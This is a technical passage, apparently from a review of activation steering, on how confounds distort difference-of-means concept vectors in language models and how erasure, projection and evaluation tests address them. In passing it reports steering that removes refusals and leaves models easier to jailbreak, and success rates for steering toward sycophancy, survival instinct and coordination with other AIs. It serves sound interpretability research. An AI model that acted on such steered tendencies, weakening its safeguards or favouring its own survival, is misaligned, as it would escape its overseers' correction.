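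$$v' = v - u\,(u \cdot v)$$

which is at right angles to $u$. In the worked example, $v$ was (1, 2.1), with the confound's component second. Deleting $u = (0, 1)$ leaves (1, 0), which is the concept alone.

The subtraction removes the whole component whatever its size, so the researcher doesn't need to know the imbalance. It works even at an imbalance of 1, where stratification and regression fail. To remove authorship from AxBench's concept vectors, for example, a researcher could have the two models that wrote the examples answer a separate set of ordinary questions, compute an authorship direction from the answers, and subtract each concept vector's component along that direction.

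The drawback is that the subtraction also removes any part of the concept that lies along $u$. If $v = a + \Delta b$ and $b$ points along $u$, then

$$v' = a - u\,(u \cdot a)$$

If $\rho$ is the cosine between the concept vector $a$ and the confound direction, projecting out the confound leaves a vector with $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the length of $a$. The cosine between this vector and $a$ is also $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

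| Cosine between concept and confound | Length that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept vector shortens the vector by only 13%, but the researcher may have wanted the part that was removed. For example, legal writing is formal, so deleting formality from a vector for legal writing also deletes some of what makes the writing sound legal.

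Whether to remove the overlap between the concept and the confound depends on how the vector will be used. Suppose the concept vector $a$ has length 1, the confound vector has length 3, and their cosine is 0.5. Perfectly balanced examples would recover $a$, but $a$ is a poor probe because its score rises by 1 when the concept is present and by 1.5 when the confound is. After the confound is projected out, the score rises by 0.75 for the concept and doesn't change for the confound. For steering, $a$ may be the better choice, because adding it changes the activations in the way the concept does.

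Deleting several confounds one after another can bring back the first, unless their directions are at right angles. Deleting the whole subspace they span avoids this. Researchers did something similar for the emotion vectors in Claude, using components they found in neutral text.

### When the confound's direction is itself confounded

Researchers usually estimate $u$ by subtracting averages too. If they use the same examples as for the concept, the difference between examples with and without the confound is

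$$\delta = b + \Delta' a$$

where $\Delta'$ is the reverse imbalance: the share of confounded examples that have the concept, minus the share of the other examples that have it. In the worked example with equal groups, 82% of the confounded examples and 11% of the rest have the concept, so $\Delta'$ is 0.71.

Deleting the direction of $\delta$ from (1, 2.1) leaves about (0.48, −0.11). This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the concept, but it isn't neutral as a probe. The concept raises its score by 0.48, and the confound now lowers it by 0.34. The ratio of the two is $\Delta'$, because a vector at right angles to $b + \Delta' a$ must satisfy

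$$v' \cdot b = -\Delta'\,(v' \cdot a)$$

The original vector scored texts with the confound far too high, and the corrected vector scores them lower for having it. At an imbalance of 1, $\delta$ and $v$ are the same vector, so removing one from the other leaves the zero vector.

The remedy is to estimate the confound's direction, $u$, from texts that all lack the concept, or separately within the target and comparison groups. The estimate will still have sampling error. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, and the concept is at right angles to both, removing the estimated direction from the vector leaves 19% of the confound's component along its true direction.

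### Linear concept erasure

Deleting $u$ from a probe gives the same scores as deleting it from every activation. Concept erasure methods edit the activations instead. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the best known of these methods, least-squares concept erasure.

LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can predict the erased attribute better than a constant guess. The LEACE paper proves that this holds exactly when the activations with and without the attribute have the same average. Removing every activation's component along the difference of means also makes the averages equal, so it gives the same guarantee, but LEACE changes the activations as little as possible.

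For a yes-or-no attribute with difference of means $\delta$, both methods subtract a multiple of $\delta$ from each activation. If $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, the edits are

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top (x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \delta} \quad\text{(plain deletion)} \qquad x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta} \quad\text{(LEACE)}$$

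Plain deletion uses the pattern $\delta$ to measure how much of the attribute an activation contains. LEACE measures it with a filter, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which has the same direction as the weights of linear discriminant analysis. *MidSteer* proves that the two edits are identical when the activations have zero mean and their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but real activations don't meet these conditions.

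*LEACE* gives an example with the four points (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The label is 1 for the first and third points and −1 for the others. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Plain deletion sets the second coordinate to zero, which removes the label but also discards what the second coordinate shared with the first. LEACE sets the second coordinate equal to the first, which removes only the label. The average squared change is 2 for plain deletion and 1 for LEACE.

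This difference matters in language models. The researchers erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several models. The original LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits per byte to predict text, and erasing random directions did not change this. Erasing parts of speech with LEACE raised the figure to 1.73, while an orthogonal projection, which does not account for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Someone who had used only the projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

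LEACE can make some activations longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some models the activations grew until the output failed, and the researchers had to blend LEACE with orthogonal projection to prevent this.

### When the concept and the confound are correlated

LEACE makes the averages equal over the whole dataset, without regard to any other concept. Suppose a researcher erases the confound in the worked example before averaging. Examples with the confound have the concept more often, so their average lies further along $a$. To make the averages equal, the edit has to push examples with the confound back along the concept. When noise is small, the confound contributes $-\Delta' a$ to the edited activations instead of $b$, and the new difference of means is

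$$v' = a - \Delta\Delta' a = (1 - \Delta\Delta')\,a \approx 0.5\,a$$

This vector points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. When noise is large and equal in every direction, LEACE becomes plain deletion and gives (0.48, −0.11) again. In both cases, examples with the confound appear to have less of the concept.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A tube appears in 39% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others. He and colleagues erased the tube from the output of an image network, then trained linear classifiers to detect a collapsed lung. They also fitted a version that erases the differences in tube status within each diagnosis. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC:

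| X-rays with a collapsed lung | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, compared with all others | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| With a tube, compared with healthy and no tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Without a tube, compared with healthy and no tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Before erasure, the classifier detected treated patients more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, treated patients were much harder for it to detect, as expected from the algebra. The performance of a small neural network trained on the same data fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a nonlinear form.

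Erasure also left the tube detectable. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifier detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.870 before LEACE and 0.771 after it. He and colleagues prove that a linear edit can remove the average difference between patients with and without tubes over the whole dataset or within each diagnosis, but not both, unless it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis. Even if the tube had no effect on the average within either diagnosis, the two groups would still differ overall, because more of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung.

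The problem is small when concept and confound are weakly correlated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, erasing within classes helped mainly in the most correlated third of pairs. In the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than ordinary LEACE. The planned comparison over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study by He and colleagues used classifiers on image embeddings, so it didn't measure the effect on steering.

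Erasing within classes keeps a classifier accurate, but it doesn't reliably clean a concept vector. When noise is small, this edit replaces the confound in each example with the amount the concept label predicts, so the difference of means is still $a + \Delta b$.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) has a similar limitation here. It extends LEACE by requiring the edit to preserve the covariance between the activations and the label for the wanted concept. That covariance is proportional to the difference of means, so recomputing that difference after the edit would give exactly the original vector, including the confound.

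When a confound is known, the simpler approach is to estimate its direction within the target and comparison groups and then remove that direction from the vector.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

These methods need labels for the confound. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes Contrastive Covariance Steering, which needs labels only for a set of concepts. The method assumes that a confound such as topic also varies among the examples of the other concepts, while the target concept does not. For a target class $t$, it has five steps.

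1. Average the activations of each class $c$ to get $\mu_c$, and average those class means to get a centre, $\mu_G$.
2. Subtract the centre from the target's mean to get the unfiltered vector, $\mu_t - \mu_G$.
3. Compute a scatter matrix for each class, which records how far its examples lie from the centre in each direction:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i (h_{c,i} - \mu_G)(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)^\top$$

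4. Subtract $r$ times the average scatter matrix of the other classes from the target's:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$$

5. Take the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ as the columns of a matrix $W$, and project the unfiltered vector onto them:

$$v_t = W W^\top (\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

The leading eigenvectors are the directions along which the target's examples lie far from the centre and examples from the other classes lie close to it. The projection keeps only the part of the vector in those directions.

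The weight $r$ largely determines whether the method removes a confound. Suppose that 90% of the target's examples and 20% of every other class's examples have the confound, and that there are enough classes to put the centre at 20%. In units of $\lVert b\rVert^2$, the target's average squared distance from the centre along the confound is $0.9 \times 0.8^2 + 0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.58$. For the other classes it is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. With $r = 1$, the confound has a large positive value and the method will tend to keep it. The value becomes negative only when $r$ exceeds about 3.6. If no other class ever has the confound, its scatter in those classes is zero and no value of $r$ will remove it.

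Like stratification and regression, this method therefore requires that the confound also occur without the concept. The only requirement it relaxes is that the confound be labeled.

### The planted-topic experiment

The experimenters tested the method on the ten AxBench concepts with the skewed dataset, in which about 90% of the examples came from just one of five topic groups. They had formed these groups from the instructions' activations. They built vectors from the skewed data and from the natural mix, and used AxBench's scoring, which combines ratings for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency into a score from 0 to 2.

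The comparison included the unfiltered vector from step 2, the vector from Contrastive Covariance Steering, and the unfiltered vector with the labelled topic direction removed.

| Vector | Cosine with the topic, skewed data | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.849 | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.071 | about 0.62 | 0.543 |
| Labelled topic direction deleted | 0 | not reported | 0.583 |

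The skewed data reduced the unfiltered vector's score by 46%. It reduced the score of Contrastive Covariance Steering by only 12%, although that method had no topic labels. On the skewed data, the method recovered 86% of the difference in score between the unfiltered vector and the one with the topic deleted.

This is good evidence that a confound can ruin a steering vector and that a projection can repair most of the damage. The simplest method, deleting one known direction, produced the best vector on the skewed data. That vector scored slightly higher than the unfiltered vector from the natural mix, so the deletion removed little useful information about these concepts. With only ten concepts, the difference may be due to chance.

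The experiment is also a favourable case for projection, because the experimenters grouped the instructions by their activations, so the topics were bound to be well separated in activation space. A confound such as irony or politeness might be spread over many directions, or might vary too little among the other classes for the method to find it.

### Steering results and their limits

In the paper's main experiment, Contrastive Covariance Steering beat six other activation-based methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, its vectors for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference of means and 0.53 for the best of the other methods.

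Prompting still scored higher than the new method on AxBench in all three models, with 1.03 for Gemma-2-9B. The new method did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Its effect also lasted longer in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, where the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%, compared with 91% to 71% for prompting and 36% to 10% for the difference of means.

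In one example from the paper, the concept was about dates in computer code. The highest-scoring tokens for the difference of means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". For the filtered vector, they were fragments of code for handling dates and times.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing confounds, because projecting a vector onto 32 directions also removes the sampling error in all the others. In the earlier example with ten texts per group and 4,096 dimensions, this projection would raise the vector's cosine with the true shift from 0.33 to about 0.97 if the 32 directions included that shift and were chosen using other examples. Contrastive Covariance Steering chooses them using the same data as the vector, so the benefit should be smaller, but it could still explain part of the gain. The planted-topic experiment is better evidence about confounds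 because the vector's cosine with the topic also fell.

On AxBench, projection also helped less when the vector was already centred. It added 0.28 to 0.36 to the score of a plain difference of means, but only 0.17 to 0.19 to the score of a vector centred on the mean of class means.

Tuning $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept also contributed to the scores. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ for every concept, the method still beat all the other activation-based methods in 10 of the 12 settings, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19. This drop is consistent with the calculation in which $r = 1$ is too small to remove a confound, although tuning could have helped for other reasons.

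A separate test varied the number of other concepts. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 to 10. Performance peaked at 20 and had declined by 50. The paper suggests that a larger set adds noise or includes concepts related to the target. Related concepts are a problem because the method treats anything they share with the target as unwanted. The method also needs enough examples in each class to estimate the scatter matrices, so it is unsuitable for very small datasets.

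A language model acting as judge gave most of the scores. Twenty-three people also rated 296 AxBench responses, and their ratings ranked five methods in the same order as the judge did. They preferred the new method to each alternative on 58% to 67% of instructions. The new method's responses expressed the concept better but were somewhat less fluent and relevant.

### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

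Researchers can also filter a vector with a sparse autoencoder, keeping some of its features and discarding the rest. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used one with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each feature separately over the positive and negative examples and kept the 1,000 to 10,000 features whose averages differed most. They then set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed the difference of means as usual.

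The tests covered six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each. The success rate was the increase in the share of outputs that showed the intended behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | After denoising, 1,000 features | After denoising, best of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% |
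| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Short-sighted choice of rewards | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 18% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best setting for each behaviour, which gives an average gain of 6 percentage points. Choosing the best of four results after the test exaggerates the gain, especially when a single prompt accounts for 2 points. With the same number of features for every behaviour, the average change ranges from −0.7 to +3.7 points. The results suggest a small benefit at most.

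Even if this method works, it addresses chance differences more than confounds, because it discards features that differ little between the groups. A systematic confound makes its features differ a lot, so the method will keep them. In the worked example, the confound's features would probably be among the first it selected.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues amplified the discarded features before computing the vectors, and steering generally became less successful. This supports their view that those features are mostly noise, but it can't show that the remaining ones represent the concept. To establish that, a researcher would have to inspect the selected features and remove the unwanted ones by hand.

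### Orthogonal vectors can still affect each other

Removing a confound's direction from a vector makes the two orthogonal, but steering with the vector may still change the confound's behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cites two papers from 2026 as evidence that orthogonal directions don't guarantee independent behaviours: one by Bhandari and colleagues on personality traits, and one by Sharma and colleagues on interventions in language models.

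One reason is that patterns and filters can differ. In the example with two sensors, the brain signal had the pattern (1, 0), and the best filter for reading it was (1, −1). The vector (0, 1) is at right angles to the signal's pattern, but adding it lowers the filter's reading by 1. A network may likewise read an attribute with weights that differ from the direction in which the attribute moves the activations. Deleting the attribute's pattern from a steering vector makes the vector neutral only for a readout in the pattern's direction.

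Networks can also use information that no linear method detects. In the experiment with celebrity photographs, LEACE reduced the AUROC of linear classifiers to exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it, and to between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images. Small neural networks still recovered the erased attributes, scoring 0.863 to 0.903. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover erased information too.

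A concept can itself cause the behaviour that a researcher is trying to exclude. Angry people use more exclamation marks, and language models learn this from their training text. If a researcher deletes the direction for exclamation marks from an anger vector, the vector no longer adds them directly at that layer. But a model writing as an angry person may still produce them, and no edit to the vector can prevent that without making the model less convincing as an angry person.

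## Testing whether a vector carries the concept

Researchers can balance their examples or delete an unwanted direction only if they know what the confound is. To check for confounds they haven't thought of, they have to test the vector. They usually test whether it detects the concept in new texts and whether adding it to the activations changes the model's output in the intended way, but a vector can pass both tests and still represent something other than the concept.

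### Detection and steering on AxBench

AxBench provides some of the best evidence for averaging. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Gemma-2-9B. For steering, they tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
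|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods didn't differ significantly at detection, so the difference of means, which needs no training, did about as well as the trained methods. The ranking changed little when only about 1% of the test texts contained the concept.

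The steering scores are much less favourable. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for concept, relevance and fluency, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores zero, and every other response scores at least 1. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least three quarters of the responses were rated 0 on at least one criterion. The score depends on the setup. For the difference of means on Gemma-2-9B, the later paper on Contrastive Covariance Steering reported 0.48, while AxBench reported 0.32 at one layer and 0.16 at the other.

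The trained probe detected the concept as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns.

The detection scores are also less impressive than they look. The word-count classifier uses no activations, yet its AUROC is only 0.028 lower than that of the difference of means. Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept but not the ordinary examples without it, so a method can score well partly by recognising GPT-4o mini's writing. The test set also contains harder negative examples, in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in a different sense. Authorship doesn't distinguish these from the examples with the concept, but the AUROC combines both kinds of negative example.

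A vector can also score low because its label is poor. The sparse autoencoder features had automatically generated labels, and Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels explained part of their poor results. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. When the features were selected and labelled with a supervised procedure, they steered nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in the original comparison. AxBench therefore tests a vector together with its label.

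A high steering score on AxBench wouldn't show that a vector carries only the intended concept, because AxBench mainly rewards getting the concept into the output. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, point out that it has no clear measure of specificity, meaning whether steering changes only the intended property. They distinguish effects on general abilities, on closely related behaviour, and on related behaviour under unusual conditions. In their example, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, so a test on ordinary harmful requests would have missed that they had become easier to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

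### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one showing the target behaviour. They computed each vector as a difference of means from matched pairs, added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how fast the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength.

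In every dataset, the vector moved some prompts in the wrong direction, and in several datasets it moved almost half of them that way. The prompts in these datasets often formed two clusters, one that moved in the right direction and one that moved in the wrong direction.

In some datasets, much of the variation in how easily the models could be steered depended on whether the target answer was presented as option A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No". The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", but the easier letter differed between datasets. In other datasets, these two factors explained little of the variation.

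Tan and colleagues had counterbalanced the answers, which keeps the effect of the answer token out of the vector. But it doesn't stop the vector from affecting the answer token. A vector for agreeableness might make "Yes" more likely whatever the question is, for instance. Suppose the vector changes the preference for the target answer to question $i$ by

$$\beta + s_i\,\gamma$$

where $\beta$ is its effect through the behaviour, $\gamma$ is its effect on saying "Yes", and $s_i$ is 1 if "Yes" is the target answer and −1 if "No" is. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the vector changes the preference by 2.5 on half the questions and by −0.5 on the other half. The average is 1, which looks like modest success, although half the questions moved backwards.

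The post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a vector for belief in gun rights whose average effect rose smoothly with strength, even though the effect went the wrong way on a sizeable share of the prompts. It also describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for a whole language task but was involved in only one of the task's two word orders. Researchers should therefore plot the effect on individual prompts and compare groups they have reason to expect to differ. Searching through many groups until one explains the variation would produce false discoveries.

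Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original instructions were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steering success depends mostly on the dataset. Some behaviours may be easier to steer, but two models given the same examples also get the same confounds, which could also explain the agreement between them.

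Later work made these failures easier to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the differences within pairs agree and when the positive and negative activations are further apart. A researcher can check both before steering, but a strong confound would produce both. The experiments by Tan and colleagues were also limited to multiple-choice questions and two models that are now old. More recent studies test directly whether a vector follows the answer or the concept.

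### A vector that learned the answer label

In the most extreme case, the concept and the answer coincide in all the examples. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found such a case in models that fail to notice contradictions. The model reads a premise and a conclusion, and has to answer "entailment" if the conclusion follows and "contradiction" if it can't be true. The table shows the four kinds of item and the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

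| Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | contradiction | 0% |

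The last conclusion isn't strictly a contradiction, since three people can all stand next to one another, but it isn't an entailment either. The model labeled nearly everything "entailment" and misclassified all 4,957 contradictions in the dataset.

Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair this with a difference of means at layer 13 of 16. They subtracted the average activation for contradictions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. Each group had 100 items, and the successes came from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples.

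Every success ended in the answer "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the label imbalance is 1. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate recognising a contradiction from being about to write "contradiction". The worked examples would also be a confound if only the successes had them.

Adding the vector to the contradiction items raised accuracy on them to 100%, and the same procedure worked in three other model families. But all these items have the same correct answer, so a program that always printed "contradiction" would also score 100%. The experimenters also switched the vector off for all other items, so the test couldn't show whether it would have done damage there.

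Their proposed test, Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the vector to related problems that the model can already solve. It has four steps:

1. Find kinds of problem that use the same answer labels and that the unsteered model gets at least 95% right.
2. Add the vector on all of these problems, with nothing to switch it off.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count how many of the new errors are the label the vector was meant to promote, and check that the change is larger than chance would produce.
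4. If accuracy stays above 95%, treat the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy collapses and the errors are mostly that one label, treat the vector as a push towards the label.

Steering reduced Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%. The number of items it wrongly labeled "contradiction" rose from 2 to 298. Five random samples of 500 items gave nearly the same result.

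The steered model still got 40% of the entailment items right, so it answered the two kinds of item differently. That doesn't mean the vector helped it recognise contradictions. If the unsteered model already preferred "entailment" a little less strongly on the contradictions, a constant push towards "contradiction" would change those answers first.

The most convincing control varied when the experimenters added the vector. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Adding the vector only at the label corrected all the contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning corrected none. If the vector improved the reasoning, adding it during the reasoning should have had some effect.

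Yuan and Vlachos also bypassed the activations by adding a constant directly to the label's logit, the score that determines how likely the model is to write it. This crude method also scored 100% when they applied it only to the contradictions, and it matched the vector's accuracy exactly on three other reasoning benchmarks of 100 items each. A vector from PCA reduced accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%, so the problem isn't limited to averages. Vectors made from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI items that the model had handled well.

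Two other controls are less informative. A vector made with randomly shuffled success and failure labels also changed every answer to "contradiction", which Yuan and Vlachos attribute to what remained of the label direction. But about half of all shuffled vectors should push towards "entailment" instead, so one vector that pushes towards "contradiction" is weak evidence. Yuan and Vlachos also fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to those of Qwen-3.5-9B and used it to transfer the vector, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. They see this as evidence that the two models share a label direction, but the map would also have transferred a direction for recognising contradictions if both models had one.

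Steering raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy to between 94% and 100%, but mainly because the model started giving its answers in the required format.

The main limitation is that the only valid case reported is Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Qwen got just 45.2% of the entailment items right without steering, which is too low for the test. Steering with its vector raised that to 74.2% by pushing the model towards "entailment". This suggests that the vector is a label direction but doesn't independently confirm it. A Gemma model would have qualified, with 98.9% right.

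Yuan and Vlachos may also have steered more strongly than necessary. They used a strength of 1.5 and write that no weaker setting repairs the contradictions without harming the other items. But their results for different strengths list an accuracy of 100% from 0.25 to 1.0 and 68% at 1.5. The 68% appears to cover both contradictions and entailments, because it matches the accuracy of a model that gets every contradiction right and 5,196 entailments wrong, which is the damage they report for the constant push. If the 100% figures cover the same items, a weaker vector would have repaired the model completely, but an appendix describes those figures as results on contradictions only. Repeating the 500-item test at a strength of 0.5 would settle the question.

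They also didn't measure the cosine between the vector and the label's direction in the output layer, and they probably overstate how common the failure is. Twelve of the 18 models they tested found fewer than 1% of the contradictions, but five of those twelve also got fewer than 10% of the entailments right, so their failure looks more like a problem with the answer format.

Cross-Rule Transfer is still a useful test, although the labels in its fourth step are too strong. Passing the test shows that a vector doesn't push every answer towards one label, but the vector could still rely on a narrower cue, such as the same name appearing twice in the conclusion. A vector that fails contains a strong push towards the label, but it may also contain some of the concept.

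### Changing the answer letters

A more flexible approach is to change what the labels mean after building the vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* calls this Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. Each example in its main dataset, NormBank, describes a behaviour in a particular setting, and the model classifies the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. While building the vectors, the researchers always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They made each vector by subtracting the average activation for one label from the average for another, using pairs of examples with the same setting and behaviour but different circumstances.

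A vector that favours "expected" over "taboo" makes the letter C more likely. This could be because C means "expected" or because the vector favours the letter itself. The researchers kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters, for instance so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The vector should now favour A if it carries the meaning, but still favour C if it carries the letter.

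The test covered all six assignments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how much the vectors increased the log-likelihood of the favoured answer relative to the subtracted one, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The middle column uses the two answers' original letters, and the last column uses the letters now assigned to their meanings.

| A, B and C stand for | Original letters | Current meanings |
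|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A test using only the original assignment would have suggested a strong vector for social norms. In the other five assignments, the effect followed the letters much more than the meanings.

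A simple calculation roughly estimates how much of the effect follows the letter and how much follows the meaning. Suppose the vector raises the favoured answer's original letter by $u$ and the letter that now carries its meaning by $w$, and lowers the subtracted answer's letters by the same amounts. In the second and third rows, where all three labels have new letters, the middle column should equal $2u - w$ and the last column $2w - u$. The averages of those rows give $u \approx 1.8$ and $w \approx 0.6$, so about three quarters of the effect follows the letter. With these values, the result for the original assignment should be 4.8, close to the measured 4.63. The last three rows give a similar split, with about four fifths following the letter. The vectors therefore carried some of the meaning, but it accounted for the smaller part of their effect.

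Each letter also always appeared in the same row of the list of options, so the researchers varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect followed the symbol's place in its sequence more than its row. A vector that had favoured C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly. In this larger test, the effect followed the symbol more than the meaning in three of the models, while the opposite was true in Qwen2.5-7B.

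The choice of layer made a large difference. Halfway through the models, the effect by meaning was about twice the effect by letter. Three quarters of the way through, the effect by letter had more than tripled and the effect by meaning was slightly negative. The choice of token mattered even more. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no effect by letter.

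The researchers then estimated which directions most affect the model's choice between letters. The part of each vector along these few directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters. The remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%, so most of a vector's squared length can contribute almost nothing to its measured success. Removing the part that affected the letters didn't make the vectors follow the meaning any better.

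Results on other tasks varied. On MNLI, the average effect across models again followed the letter, although Qwen followed the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter under all five new assignments. This may be due to the choice of layers rather than the task, because the researchers used middle layers, where the letter had little influence on NormBank either.

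A better design would use all six assignments when building the vector, so that each letter stands for each label equally often. Each letter's own effect would then cancel out, as the effect of "Yes" does in counterbalanced pairs. Researchers would still need to check each assignment separately afterwards, as the results of Tan and colleagues show.

Even a vector that follows the meaning of multiple-choice answers may not change what a model writes. The same paper tested published vectors for three behaviours on two Llama-2 chat models, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Three language models rated the open-ended answers, and their ratings agreed closely with people's on a sample of 180. The hallucination vector increased the behaviour in both formats. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on open-ended ones. The sycophancy vector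 slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but increased sycophancy in the open-ended answers. The two formats used different steering strengths, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but a researcher using only multiple choice would have been wrong about two of the three vectors.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even if a vector passed every behavioural test a researcher could think of, that wouldn't show that the model represents the concept in that direction, because many other vectors would pass the same tests.

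Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each output logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. For weak steering with strength $\alpha$, the change in the logits is approximately $\alpha J v$. If there is a direction $v_0$ that doesn't affect the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. As an example, imagine an activation with two numbers, of which only the first affects the output. Steering with (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −3) then gives identical results. As probes, the three vectors would behave very differently, because (1, 5) responds five times as strongly to the second number as to the first.

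The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect. The models have far more logits than numbers in an activation, so the Jacobian could have full rank, and then no such direction would exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that its effective rank is lower, but this means only that some directions have small effects. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Two vectors are indistinguishable only if the difference between them has no effect on any prompt.

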